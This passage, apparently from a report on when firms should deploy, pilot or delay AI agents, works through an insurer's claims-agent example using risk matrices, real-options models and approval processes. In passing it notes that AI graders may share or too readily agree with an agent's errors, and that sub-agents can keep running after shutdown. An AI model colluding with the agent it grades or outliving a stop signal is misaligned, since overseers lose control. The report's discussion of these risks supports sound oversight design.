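The agent's residual score of 5 depends on the daily check stopping three failures in four. Quinn and colleagues describe the current score as an estimate made before any response, but elsewhere they tell staff to allow for "existing and planned controls". Staff could therefore lower a score because of a control that nobody has built yet. If the insurer's check stops only one failure in four, the yearly chance of failure is 6%, the expected loss is £12 million and the score is 10.

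This favours deployment, and the agent's sponsor has good reason to be optimistic. *Risk matrices*, an article from the University of Ballarat in Australia, lists what people use matrices for, including justifying a proposal and demonstrating that a control works. The sponsor could do both by pointing to the drop from 10 to 5, although that drop is only a forecast.

Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to check that controls work. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose a clearer way to record the result. Staff rate each capability a deployment needs, including its controls, as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. Owning an evaluation tool doesn't count as evidence that the agent has passed an evaluation. Under this rule, the insurer's daily check would start as "not yet demonstrated", and the committee would know that the 5 was provisional.

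Giving untested controls no credit would bias the score the other way, because the agent would keep its inherent score of 10, as if the check were certain to fail. Showing both scores, and how much evidence there is that the check works, would be fairer than choosing one.

### Losses that adoption would not prevent

A row for inaction normally describes what happens if the company does nothing. Deploying the agent may not prevent the whole £3 million loss, because the agent may arrive late, handle fewer claims than planned or fail to win back customers who left for other reasons. Counting the whole loss as the benefit of deployment can therefore overstate the case for it. If the agent prevents half the loss and still has a 2% chance of serious failure, the insurer is £2.5 million a year worse off for deploying it, compared with £1 million if the agent prevents the whole loss.

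Staff also tend to reduce the score for agent failure to allow for planned controls, but they may leave the inaction score unchanged even though the insurer has other ways to respond to cheaper rivals. Cuneo and colleagues ask for a credible alternative, such as conventional automation or a service delivered by people. If ordinary software could prevent £2 million of the £3 million loss, the agent could prevent at most £1 million more, and the case for taking its risks would be much weaker.

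The register also has a "Mission & Value" category, which covers poor adoption, delay and costs that exceed the benefits. A company could use it to record the risk that the agent will deliver less than promised. This is a risk of deploying the agent, though, and the category doesn't cover what a company loses by not having one.

A register can also score the risk of inaction too low if it counts only losses from the insurer's current position and leaves out new customers the agent might win, which favours delay.

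### Time horizons and the missing pilot

The insurer's two rows both cover one year. Quinn and colleagues recommend a consistent time frame for likelihoods, but a strategy team may plan over five years while the risk team reviews risks annually. Comparing a £15 million expected loss from five years of inaction with a £4 million expected loss from one year of agent failures favours deployment. Over five years, the expected loss from agent failures would be £20 million. The chance of at least one serious failure would be $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%, if the years are independent, which moves the agent up to likelihood band 2.

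Using one year for both rows creates a different problem, because some losses build slowly. Customers may stay until their policies expire, so the first year without an agent can look harmless, which favours delay. Deployment can also cause slow harms. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents across 2,078 job tasks. They classed 21.3% as "capability erosion", such as workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent. A panel of 45 workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible. The percentage describes what the model generated, so it can't show how often skills fade in real workplaces. But a one-year estimate would probably miss a claims handler who slowly forgets how to judge a difficult claim, and that omission favours deployment.

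The insurer's register also has no row for a pilot. Quinn and colleagues add four responses to an opportunity (realise, share, enhance or accept) to the usual four responses to a threat, but none of the eight is a pilot. Staff could enter a pilot as a form of mitigation, but nothing prompts them to estimate its costs and benefits separately. With only two rows, the choice appears to be full deployment or none, so a high score for inaction leads to full deployment and a frightening failure row leads to refusal. A pilot's value also depends partly on what the company would learn from it, which the likelihood and impact bands don't measure.

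Cuneo and colleagues come closer to including a middle option. They record the agent's current permissions separately from the wider permissions the company may want later, and they say a less independent agent can be the right choice if it delivers the intended benefit at lower cost or exposure. Their risk score doesn't automatically determine how independent the agent is, so the insurer could let the agent recommend settlements while staff made the payments. The paper demonstrates the method on a fictional bank, and nobody has yet shown that it improves real decisions.

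### Thresholds in a register built for agents

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, offers a more detailed register of agent risks. Under its method, the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, a team lists what its agent can do, such as search the internet or carry out business transactions, and looks up the risks attached to each capability. The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.

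The organisation sets minimum scores for impact and likelihood, and a risk has to reach both to require explicit mitigation. In one example, an agent that compiles research has 38 applicable risks. Minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood reduce these to 10, which call for 17 controls. For an agent that builds and deploys simple web apps, a more cautious company sets both minimums at 3, and 25 of 48 risks remain.

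A serious failure of the insurer's agent, with impact 5 and likelihood 1, would drop off the list under either set of minimums, even if the loss were £2 billion. Multiplying the bands would keep it on the list with a score of 5, so separate minimums favour deployment even more. Khoo and colleagues let each organisation choose its own minimums, and one that worried about rare disasters could set the likelihood minimum at 1 for any risk with an impact of 5.

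They also suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases, which stops the register from filling up with far-fetched scenarios. But a new kind of agent can fail in a way nobody has documented, so this filter also makes deployment look safer than it may be.

This register excludes inaction because every entry has to describe a failure and a resulting safety or security hazard. That is reasonable for a tool meant to select controls for an agent somebody already wants to build. A committee that used the same register to decide whether to build the agent would see no downside to refusing, which pushes towards delay. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

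### Separate limits for separate losses

A proposal from 2026 would do away with the single score altogether. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that no defensible exchange rate converts a leaked customer record into dollars or into a breach of the rules. They work at the Federal Reserve but give only their own views. They propose a limit for each kind of loss and a cap on irreversible disasters:

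$$\mathrm{ES}_{0.99}(X_k) \le B_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad P(\text{irreversible disaster}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $X_k$ is the loss of kind $k$, such as money, exposed data or compliance breaches, and $B_k$ is the company's limit for it. $\mathrm{ES}_{0.99}$, the expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. An agent has to meet every limit, so a good result on money can't make up for a bad one on data. The company chooses which kinds of loss to include, so harm to people outside it has a limit only if the company sets one.

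For the insurer, this reverses the register's ranking. With a 2% yearly chance of a £200 million failure, the worst 1% of years all contain one, so the expected shortfall is £200 million. With a 0.5% chance, half of those years contain one, so the expected shortfall is £100 million, compared with £5 million for inaction. If the insurer limited expected shortfall to £50 million, it would have to turn down both versions of the agent, including the one that improves its expected position by £0.5 million a year. This makes sense for a small insurer that a £200 million loss would bankrupt, but a very large one might be giving up a worthwhile gain.

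Nagaraj and Lee also show that multiplying average probabilities by average losses can give the wrong answer even when every estimate is a proper number. In their simulation, an attack on an agent makes harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in reach at the same time, so multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per customer session when the simulated average is $1,775. Their figures are illustrative and don't come from a real company, but a risk team that estimated the insurer's likelihood and impact separately could make the same mistake and understate the danger of deploying.

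The cap on disasters also has to account for the number of sessions. A limit of one irreversible event per thousand sessions allows a thousand such events a year if the agent runs a million sessions. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want companies to make the worst actions impossible. The insurer could set its payment system to reject any transfer from the agent above £5,000.

Under this scheme, finance would own the limit on money, security or privacy staff the limit on data, and compliance staff the limit on breaches. No one would own the loss from waiting. The calculation finds the cheapest set of controls that meets all the limits, but it leaves out the benefits of using the agent. The scheme is much better than a matrix at identifying the risk of a rare disaster, but on its own it favours delay.

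### Registers as prompts for discussion

Defenders of registers can reply that these criticisms take the scores too literally. Julian Talbot thinks matrices work well for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop and for presenting complex data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises matrices, notes that supporters also value them when there is little or no data, as with a company's first AI agent. The insurer's 2% is a guess, and a claims manager and a lawyer who disagree about whether it belongs in band 1 or band 2 may discover that one of them didn't know about the supplier's updates.

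This is a good defence of the conversation, but discussing one row is unlikely to reveal the value of the other. Commsrisk's *Are You Still Using Risk Matrices?* quotes John Bugalla and James Kallman, who say that registers and their coloured charts can be useful for known threats, fall short once opportunities matter too, and are useless for a company that wants to grow. "Useless" goes too far, since the insurer's strategy team could add a line for lost future business. But the team would have to attend the workshop, and companies often run these exercises with risk and compliance staff.

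The bias towards deployment in the first version of the insurer's register depends on such a line, so it matters how often real registers contain one. Published examples are a poor guide. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology examined 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices as good practice and demonstrated their use in areas such as safety and inspection. These demonstrations, written by people who favoured the method, can't show how often companies' working registers include the cost of doing too little. The review also covers range compression and centring bias, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Centring bias might help the insurer a little, because moving the agent's failure from bands 1 and 5 to bands 2 and 4 would raise its score from 5 to 8.

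## When deploying now beats a pilot or a delay

A framework is biased towards deployment if it leads a company to deploy when a pilot or a delay would have been worth more. Judging whether the insurer's register does this requires working out what the agent is worth under each choice. The standard economic theory of such timing decisions implies that a company should often postpone an investment even when the expected return is positive.

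### What waiting is worth

A company that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it uses up when it invests. If it can't get its money back and would know more by waiting, the project's return has to cover the value of the lost option too. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel set out this argument in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

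*Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a firm that can spend $1,600 to start making one widget a year. A widget now sells for $200, but next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, investing today is worth $600 on average, so an ordinary business case would approve it. But waiting a year and investing only if the price has risen is worth about $773 in today's money. The firm loses a year's sales by waiting, but it avoids spending $1,600 to make widgets that sell for only $100.

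Waiting is better here only because the firm can't undo the investment. If it could get the full $1,600 back as soon as the price fell, investing now would be worth about $827. Investing now would be worth at least as much as waiting if the refund were $1,480 or more.

When benefits drift up and down continuously, the standard theory gives a hurdle that a project's value has to clear:

$$\frac{V^*}{I} = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + \mu\beta - r = 0$$

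$V^*$ is the project value at which the company should commit, $I$ is the cost it can't recover, $r$ is the discount rate, $\mu$ is the average growth of the benefits and $\sigma$ is their volatility. $\beta$ is the positive solution of the second equation. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2.5%, the company should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost if volatility is 20% a year, and about 2.9 times if it is 40%. A committee that approves every AI project with a positive expected return therefore approves too early, as long as the cost can't be recovered and waiting only delays the benefits.

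### Deploy, pilot or wait

The insurer can also run a pilot, an option the standard theory leaves out. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying now, running a pilot and delaying in one model. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and enterprise software, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. His conclusion that many companies should hold back from full deployment doesn't obviously serve that interest, though his case for modular systems might benefit some software companies.

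The model has two periods, now and later. In each period, a company that runs an AI system earns $A \times k \times m$, where $A$ is the size of the task, $k$ is the company's skill at using AI and $m$ is how good the available AI is.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Tewari's example |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Economic size of the task | 1 |
| $m_0$ | Quality of AI today (the "frontier") | 1 |
| $M$, $\mu_M$ | Quality of AI at the later date, which is uncertain, and its average | $\mu_M$ varies |
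| $k_0$ | The company's skill today | 0.8 |
| $I$ | Cost of full deployment, which it can't recover | 2 |
| $d$ | Skill gained from full deployment | 0.2 |
| $\ell$ | Skill gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| $p$ | Cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
| $\rho$ | Modularity, the share of AI's later improvement that a system installed today can use | varies |
| $\delta$ | Value today of one unit of money at the later date | 0.95 |

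The values of deploying ($D$), running a pilot ($P$) and waiting ($W$) are

$$D = A k_0 m_0 - I + \delta A (k_0 + d)\,[\,m_0 + \rho(\mu_M - m_0)\,]$$

$$P = -p + \delta\, E[\max(A(k_0 + \ell)M - I,\ 0)]$$

$$W = \delta\, E[\max(A k_0 M - I,\ 0)]$$

where $E$ means the average over all the values $M$ might take. A company that deploys now pays $I$ and earns money in both periods, but its system picks up only a fraction $\rho$ of later progress. If it waits, it pays nothing now, sees how good AI has become, and deploys only if that is profitable. After a pilot it faces the same later choice with more skill, having paid $p$ and earned nothing in the meantime.

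Uncertainty helps a company that pilots or waits because of the "max" in the last two formulas. In Tewari's example, if the later frontier is certain to be 1.8, waiting is worth nothing, because deploying later would earn $0.8 \times 1.8 = 1.44$ and cost 2. A pilot is worth 0.032. Now suppose the frontier will be either 1.0 or 2.6 with equal odds, which keeps the average at 1.8. A company that piloted or waited doesn't deploy in the bad case and earns more in the good one, so the value of waiting rises to 0.038 and the value of a pilot to 0.412. The value of deploying now stays the same. It depends only on the average, because a company that has already paid $I$ gains as much from a good surprise as it loses from an equally large bad one.

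The only danger in this model is that the system will become outdated. The system's earnings are never negative, so the model leaves out failures such as an agent refusing valid claims for six weeks. An insurer would have to reduce the value of deploying, whether now or later, by the expected loss from such failures. It might also increase the value of deploying now if it could quickly switch off an agent that was doing badly.

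### What the example shows

Tewari calculates the three values for several cases. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real companies.

| Expected frontier $\mu_M$ | Modularity $\rho$ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
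| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Faster AI progress can be a reason to hold off on deploying. With modularity at 0.2, raising the expected frontier from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now but 0.609 to the value of a pilot. The modularity needed to justify deploying now also rises, from about 0.48 to about 0.73. Rapid progress is therefore a poor reason to install today's AI in a system that would be expensive to upgrade, though a better reason to learn how to use AI.

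A pilot can also be a worse choice than waiting. With the expected frontier at 1.8, it beats waiting only if it costs less than about 0.223, and a pilot that taught the company nothing it could use later would be worth −0.106. Tewari warns that a polished demonstration may teach very little. At the insurer, a pilot might teach staff how to measure wrongful refusals and which claims need a person, and both lessons would still apply if the insurer changed models.

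The pilot's lead in the second row depends on Tewari's undefended assumption that a company learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment (0.4 against 0.2). He himself says that a company may learn more from full deployment, because staff see the system under real conditions. If both values were 0.4, deploying now would be worth 0.122, slightly more than the pilot's 0.117. The model also assumes that the amount learned is known in advance, but a company may discover from a real pilot that the agent doesn't work at all. This makes pilots more valuable than the table suggests.

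### How a claimed cost of delay changes the answer

Competition can make waiting expensive. Tewari allows for this by subtracting one cost of delay from the pilot and another from waiting. He doesn't calculate how large these costs would have to be to change the best choice, though this takes only simple arithmetic on his table.

In the second row, the pilot is worth 0.117 and deploying is worth −0.098, a difference of 0.215. Waiting is worth 0.112 more than deploying. Deploying now therefore becomes the best choice if delay costs more than 0.215 under the pilot and more than 0.112 under waiting. The company would still expect to lose money by deploying, but less than it would by piloting or waiting.

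A row for inaction in the risk register is an estimate of this kind of cost. Suppose full deployment would cost the insurer £10 million, so that each 0.1 in the table is worth £0.5 million. Deploying then loses about £0.5 million and a pilot gains about £0.6 million. If the inaction row adds more than about £1.1 million in lost business to the pilot's costs, deploying looks better than the pilot. If the pilot would not in fact lose that business, an insurer that deploys gives up a gain of £0.6 million and takes a loss of £0.5 million.

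The insurer's risk register, scored earlier, listed an expected loss of £3 million a year from not adopting the agent. If the committee charges all of that to the pilot, deployment wins easily. But a pilot that delays the full launch by three months might cost only a quarter of that, £0.75 million, and would still be the better option. The register had no row for a pilot, so nobody would have had to distinguish the loss from a three-month delay from the loss from a full year without the agent.

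The double counting described earlier can happen here too, because $D$ already includes what the company earns by using AI in the first period, while $P$ and $W$ don't. The cost of delay should therefore cover only further losses, such as customers who leave for good.

### When outsiders pay

When modularity is 0.8, as in the third row, the company should deploy even if delay causes no loss, because deploying is worth 0.358 and the pilot 0.117. Tewari counts only the company's own gains. Subtracting harm to outsiders again goes beyond his paper, but if deploying now would harm them by over 0.241 more than running a pilot first, the pilot is better for the company and outsiders combined. The company still prefers to deploy, because its 0.358 excludes that harm.

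At the insurer's scale, 0.241 is about £1.2 million. Only the extra harm from deploying now counts, because a pilot may also harm some claimants and may lead to full deployment later. That extra harm includes wrongful refusals that a pilot would have exposed, but not those that would happen under either plan.

Benefits to outsiders can reverse the result in the same way. With modularity at 0.2, the company should run a pilot, but deploying now would be better for society if claimants gained more than 0.215 from faster payments.

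### When delay really costs something

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled one way that delay can cost a firm money. Two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the first to adopt takes profit from the other. Each wants to adopt just before its rival, so the first adoption moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. If the advantage of going first is small, both firms may instead wait and adopt together later. Adopting second can therefore cause a real loss, but the race to avoid it can use up most of what the winner hoped to gain.

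How much this matters depends on whether customers come back. Home insurance usually renews every year, so a household that leaves in March for a cheaper policy could return the next March if the insurer has caught up. A bank that loses a company's whole payments business might not get it back for a decade. Tewari also says a late adopter might lose data rights, distribution, influence over standards and scarce implementation staff. The data argument is probably weaker than it sounds for the insurer, because it already has years of past claims to test an agent on. But an early deployer does get a record of how claimants respond to the agent, which past claims can't provide.

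Learning by doing is a better argument for moving early. The case for waiting assumes that useful information arrives whether or not the company invests. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, show what happens when it doesn't. A drug company can't find out whether a drug works by waiting, only by running trials, and it can stop if the trials go badly. In the special case where only investment reveals the project's cost and the firm doesn't discount the future, it should invest as long as the expected remaining cost $C$ is below

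$$C^* = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\right)V$$

where $V$ is the payoff and $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty. With $\sigma$ at 0.4, it is worth starting a project that looks likely to cost up to 8% more than it will return. More uncertainty makes the firm invest sooner. Crouzet and Eberly offer this as one explanation of why US spending on research and development falls less in recessions than spending on equipment and buildings, though the data they present don't test the mechanism directly.

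The insurer faces both kinds of uncertainty. It will learn how good next year's models are by waiting, but someone has to try an agent on its claims to find out whether the agent misreads the insurer's exclusion clauses. That favours trying the agent soon, but usually in a pilot, which can show whether it makes these mistakes at a fraction of the cost of deployment.

A pilot is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a serious failure has a 2% chance of happening in a year of full use, it has only about a 0.5% chance of happening during a three-month pilot, even at full volume. The insurer would do better to provoke the failure in a test, for example by swapping in a different version of the model and seeing how the agent handles difficult claims.

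A little evidence suggests that adopting AI early can bring few of the expected benefits. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) classes companies that recruited AI specialists in 2016 or 2017 as early adopters and the rest as late adopters, then tests whether AI capability helped companies more where AI readiness was higher. It did for late adopters, with coefficients of 0.106 and 0.074 in two sets of regressions, but the early adopters' coefficients of 0.013 and 0.003 were not distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that companies that adopt before readiness peaks miss its benefits. That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the two groups may differ in many other ways. Specialists hired in 2016 also worked with very different technology from today's agents.

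### How rivals can frighten each other into moving early

Two companies can both deploy too early even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose two insurers face the figures above, so that a pilot is worth about £0.6 million to each and full deployment loses about £0.5 million, but an insurer that pilots while its rival deploys also loses £2 million of business.

If both insurers run pilots, each gains £0.6 million and has no reason to switch. If both deploy, each loses £0.5 million, but one that went back to a pilot while its rival stayed deployed would lose £1.4 million. With these numbers, an insurer should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than about 54% likely to deploy.

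Boards can easily get that estimate wrong. The surveys described at the start put the share of companies using AI at anywhere from under a fifth to nearly 70%. None of them measures how many insurers let an agent settle claims. Still, a director who used the high figure to predict rivals' plans would vote to deploy, while one who used the low figure would vote for the pilot. If both boards use the high figure, both deploy, and each sees the other's launch as proof that it was right.

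Better information about the rival would solve that problem, but not if the £2 million lost by the slower insurer went to the faster one. Deploying against a rival that was still running a pilot would then gain £1.5 million, more than the £0.6 million from a pilot. Each insurer would do better by deploying whatever the other did, so both would deploy and each would lose £0.5 million. To avoid this, they would need a binding rule or some other change in what they stood to gain.

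*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a related problem among companies that develop AI. Two firms advance a technology, and each step raises the risk of a disaster that ends the profits of both. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the risk is 3%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because the firm that is ahead determines the risk for both.

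If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where even a firm that expected its rival to stand still would want to stop. If they find out slowly, neither may ever stop, because the first to stop falls behind for too long before its rival responds. If a firm also suspects that its rival would never stop, finding out faster can make matters worse at first, because each may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

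This model is about research races, so it applies only loosely to adoption. A failed claims agent mostly hurts one insurer and its customers rather than every company in the market. But companies adopting AI also get slow and poor information about their rivals. An insurer may not find out for a year whether a rival's press release about AI agents describes a company-wide system or 200 test claims.

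### Taking smaller steps

Waiting is valuable because a company can't undo some commitments, so one response is to make the commitments smaller. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models how AI developers release their products. A developer can issue a "patch", which costs little and is easy to reverse, or a "pivot", such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo. The developer acts only when the product's condition crosses one of two thresholds, which produces long periods without changes, frequent patches and rare pivots.

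Buhai then considers companies with debt. If a new owner could easily redo a change after a default, borrowing doesn't affect when the company makes it. Otherwise, borrowing can delay a pivot, but the value lost is never more than the expected cost, in today's money, of making the least reversible change after a takeover. Buhai therefore suggests that regulators certify reversibility by checking that a company can roll back a release, turn features off separately and try changes on a few users first. He adds that a label would be useless unless it were based on practical tests, such as how long a rollback takes.

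The model is about companies that make AI, and Buhai proposes tests of it but doesn't run them. Its measure of welfare adds up the gains of the developer and its customers, which includes an insurer that buys the AI but not the insurer's claimants. Still, an insurer can build its own ladder. The agent might first recommend settlements for staff to approve, then pay claims under £200, then claims under £1,000, with a rollback test before each step. If the insurer can undo a step cheaply, that step doesn't need to earn the large extra return that a permanent one would need under the theory.

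The case for deploying now is weaker when a deployment is hard to reverse. An insurer that has laid off its claims handlers can't quickly return to the old system, however good its software is. A deployment may also be reversible for the company but not for other people, such as a family that accepted too small a payout after a fire and has already sold the house.

Liu's *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* applies the same theory to the choice among AI alone, people alone, a division of tasks, and AI whose work people correct. Volatile demand raises the hurdle for every option, and AI with human correction has the lowest. That ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. In the main example, human correction more than triples the AI's profit, to about two and a half times the profit from people working alone, so its low hurdle is unsurprising.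 The model is better evidence that uncertainty delays every kind of change than that human review always pays.

### Whether uncertainty has slowed companies down

If companies follow the theory, uncertainty about AI should have made some of them hold back. Tewari cites a 2026 working paper by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, who found that companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. They attribute this to the value of waiting while basic facts about the technology were unknown. Tewari also cites Yue and Zhou's (2025) study of how uncertainty affects the value of companies' AI investments as evidence that uncertainty can make waiting more valuable.

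A company's total investment can fall without any delay in adopting AI. A company that expected to need fewer staff might spend more on AI but cancel a new office, and so invest less overall.

In a companion study, *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, an overlapping team (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared US corporate bonds in the two years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to generative AI, a company's credit spread, the interest it pays above government bonds, widened by nearly 0.08 percentage points relative to less exposed companies. The share prices of exposed companies rose over the same period. The researchers argue that AI gave these companies an option to restructure their workforces, with unknown costs and chances of success. Shareholders keep most of the gain if the restructuring succeeds,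 while lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. This supports the idea that investors see AI as a valuable but uncertain option. The bond prices don't show when companies used that option, but they suggest that a board acting for shareholders might accept a gamble that its lenders would refuse.

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) built an index from newspaper articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. Unexpected rises in the index were followed by lower share prices, shorter working hours and lower wages, with smaller and briefer effects on employment and output. Reyes didn't measure companies' investment in AI, so the study can't show whether companies delayed projects.

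*Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies* provides more direct evidence of how companies time these decisions. It finds that companies adjust planned investments in AI and green technology after seeing how the stock market reacts to the announcement, and that they are more likely to do so when they face greater uncertainty. This fits the theory well, because an announcement costs little and lets a company learn something before spending the money. But investors have never seen the insurer's agent handle a claim, and if they share the directors' fear of falling behind, the board will learn very little from their approval about whether the agent is ready.

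## How deployments are approved, delayed or waved through

An approval gate is the point at which someone must authorise an AI system before it goes into use. The insurer has to use its register scores, and any estimate of the value of waiting, to decide whether to approve, reject or delay the system. Some surveys describe agents stuck in trials because nobody will sign off on them, while others describe staff and suppliers using AI without asking anyone, and both can happen in the same company.

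### Seven steps for the claims agent

Companies' approval processes differ, but a complete one has seven steps, starting with intake. The claims department fills in a form describing what the agent will do, which records it can change, who supplies the model and who is responsible for the results. The risk team learns about the agent only if somebody fills in this form.

The team then puts the agent in a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. A tool that drafts letters might need one manager's approval, while an agent that pays claims might need a committee's. Cuneo and colleagues' scale of agent independence could help the team choose a tier. At level 2, a person approves each consequential action outside the company. At level 3, the agent carries out a defined class of actions alone, and at level 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision. As they point out, the scale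 doesn't measure risk. An agent that recommends £200,000 fire settlements for a tired handler to approve could do more damage than one that pays £50 luggage claims by itself.

The next stage is assessment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, suggests starting in a sealed-off environment with few agents and few permitted actions. Testers add complexity as they come to trust the controls, and they deliberately introduce faults, such as a corrupted record or a delayed reply.

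*agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a company could pick a definition of loss, or a margin, that favours approval. Suppose an insurer will tolerate reviewers overturning 3% of the agent's decisions, and the test gives 3.4%. The deployment's sponsor might then argue that the limit should have been 4%, or that refusals under £500 shouldn't count. Writing down the measure and the decision rule before anyone sees the results would prevent this.

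Someone outside the claims department then reviews the assessment. Companies often use another AI model to grade an agent's work, but Reid and colleagues warn that the grader may make the same mistakes as the agent or agree with it too readily. In that case, the grade does not give the insurer an independent second opinion.

Cuneo and colleagues' method requires evidence that the technology can do the job; permission under the law, contracts and company policy; and a named person who is accountable for accepting the remaining risk. That person can attach conditions to the authorisation, such as a £1,000 limit on each payment.

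Monitoring begins at launch and tends to become less effective over time. Reviewers come to trust the agent, tire of repeated requests and may lose the skill to spot its errors. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's load and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many are caught. The insurer could try this on the daily check that lowered the agent's score from 10 to 5. If handlers miss most of the planted errors, the check is unlikely to stop three failures in four.

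Someone needs the authority and the means to withdraw an AI agent. Other agents that it started may keep running after staff shut it down, so the stop signal has to reach all of them. Companies also have to be willing to stop projects. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents in the group that IBM classed as high-impact said they stop or reduce investment in projects that fail to deliver, compared with 46% of the others.

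### What a refusal leaves behind

An insurer that deploys an AI agent has a signed, dated approval on file, but it can end up not deploying one without anyone making or recording a decision to wait. The committee asks for another test, the item slips to the next meeting, and after a few months the sponsor moves on to something else.

A review committee learns much less from the deployments it refuses than from those it approves. Each failed deployment gives it a reason to tighten its approval standards, but it never sees comparable evidence for loosening them, so over time it should delay deployments too much.

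Sponsors can push for approval by bringing a refused proposal back, while an approval usually ends the argument. Suppose a committee has a 20% chance of passing a bad proposal at each hearing. Over three independent hearings, the chance that it passes at least once is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. The real figure should be lower, because the same people would probably remember their earlier objections. But a persistent sponsor with friends on the committee still has a better than 20% chance of getting a bad proposal through.

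The assessment by Cuneo and colleagues partly fills the gap in the records. When the evidence can't support the independence a sponsor asks for, the assessment records what is missing and which alternatives are available. The insurer could add the expected cost of delay and a date for reconsidering. It could also run a few rejected agents on past claims, without letting them pay anyone, and compare their answers with what handlers decided. This would give the committee some evidence about the proposals it turned down.

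### Agents nobody will sign for

Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk management holds agents back because it requires an assessor to examine each new activity before launch, with its scope fully listed. An agent's actions are too open-ended to list, so assessors refuse to authorise behaviour they can't characterise or guarantee, and many agents never get past experiments.

The report has no figures for how many agents this affects. It bases its account of current practice on conversations with selected companies, including insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. These conversations show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how often assessors were wrong to refuse. An assessor may be right to refuse to sign for an agent that nobody understands.

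Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits the old assessment. Reid and colleagues mention Allianz's Nemo, which handles simple insurance claims within structured procedures. But restricting an agent also removes some of its uses. If an insurer's agent may only settle luggage claims under £200 by following fixed steps, ordinary software might do the job more cheaply.

Reid and colleagues raise two other possibilities. The agent could submit its plans for approval, so that the company authorises each plan instead of the agent as a whole. Or managers could treat it like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence builds up. They point out that the comparison has limits, because nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it answerable. The apprentice approach resembles the series of small, reversible steps described earlier, and it would give assessors something they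 could reasonably sign.

Surveys suggest that delay is widespread. In the IBM and Oxford Economics survey, 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed "AI-driven action". But these respondents were responsible for AI strategy, governance, implementation or results, so many of them probably wanted projects to move faster. "AI-driven action" may also include the daily work of systems already in use. The figure also doesn't show how long the delays lasted, so a week's wait for a privacy check counts the same as a year's.

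In a survey of chief information officers described in ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks*, 85% said their inability to explain AI outcomes had delayed or stopped projects. In the same survey, 74% regretted at least one major AI decision in the previous 18 months. That figure is harder to interpret because those decisions could include going ahead as well as holding off.

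In a Grant Thornton survey of 950 business leaders, the most common explanation for AI underperformance or failure has been described in two ways, so the result doesn't show whether too much control or too little is holding companies back. Respondents could name up to three organisational causes. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that 46% chose "governance or compliance barriers", which sounds like a complaint about too much control. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) describes the same cause as governance and compliance "failures". It seems to see too little control, warning that most organisations are scaling AI they can't explain, measure or defend.

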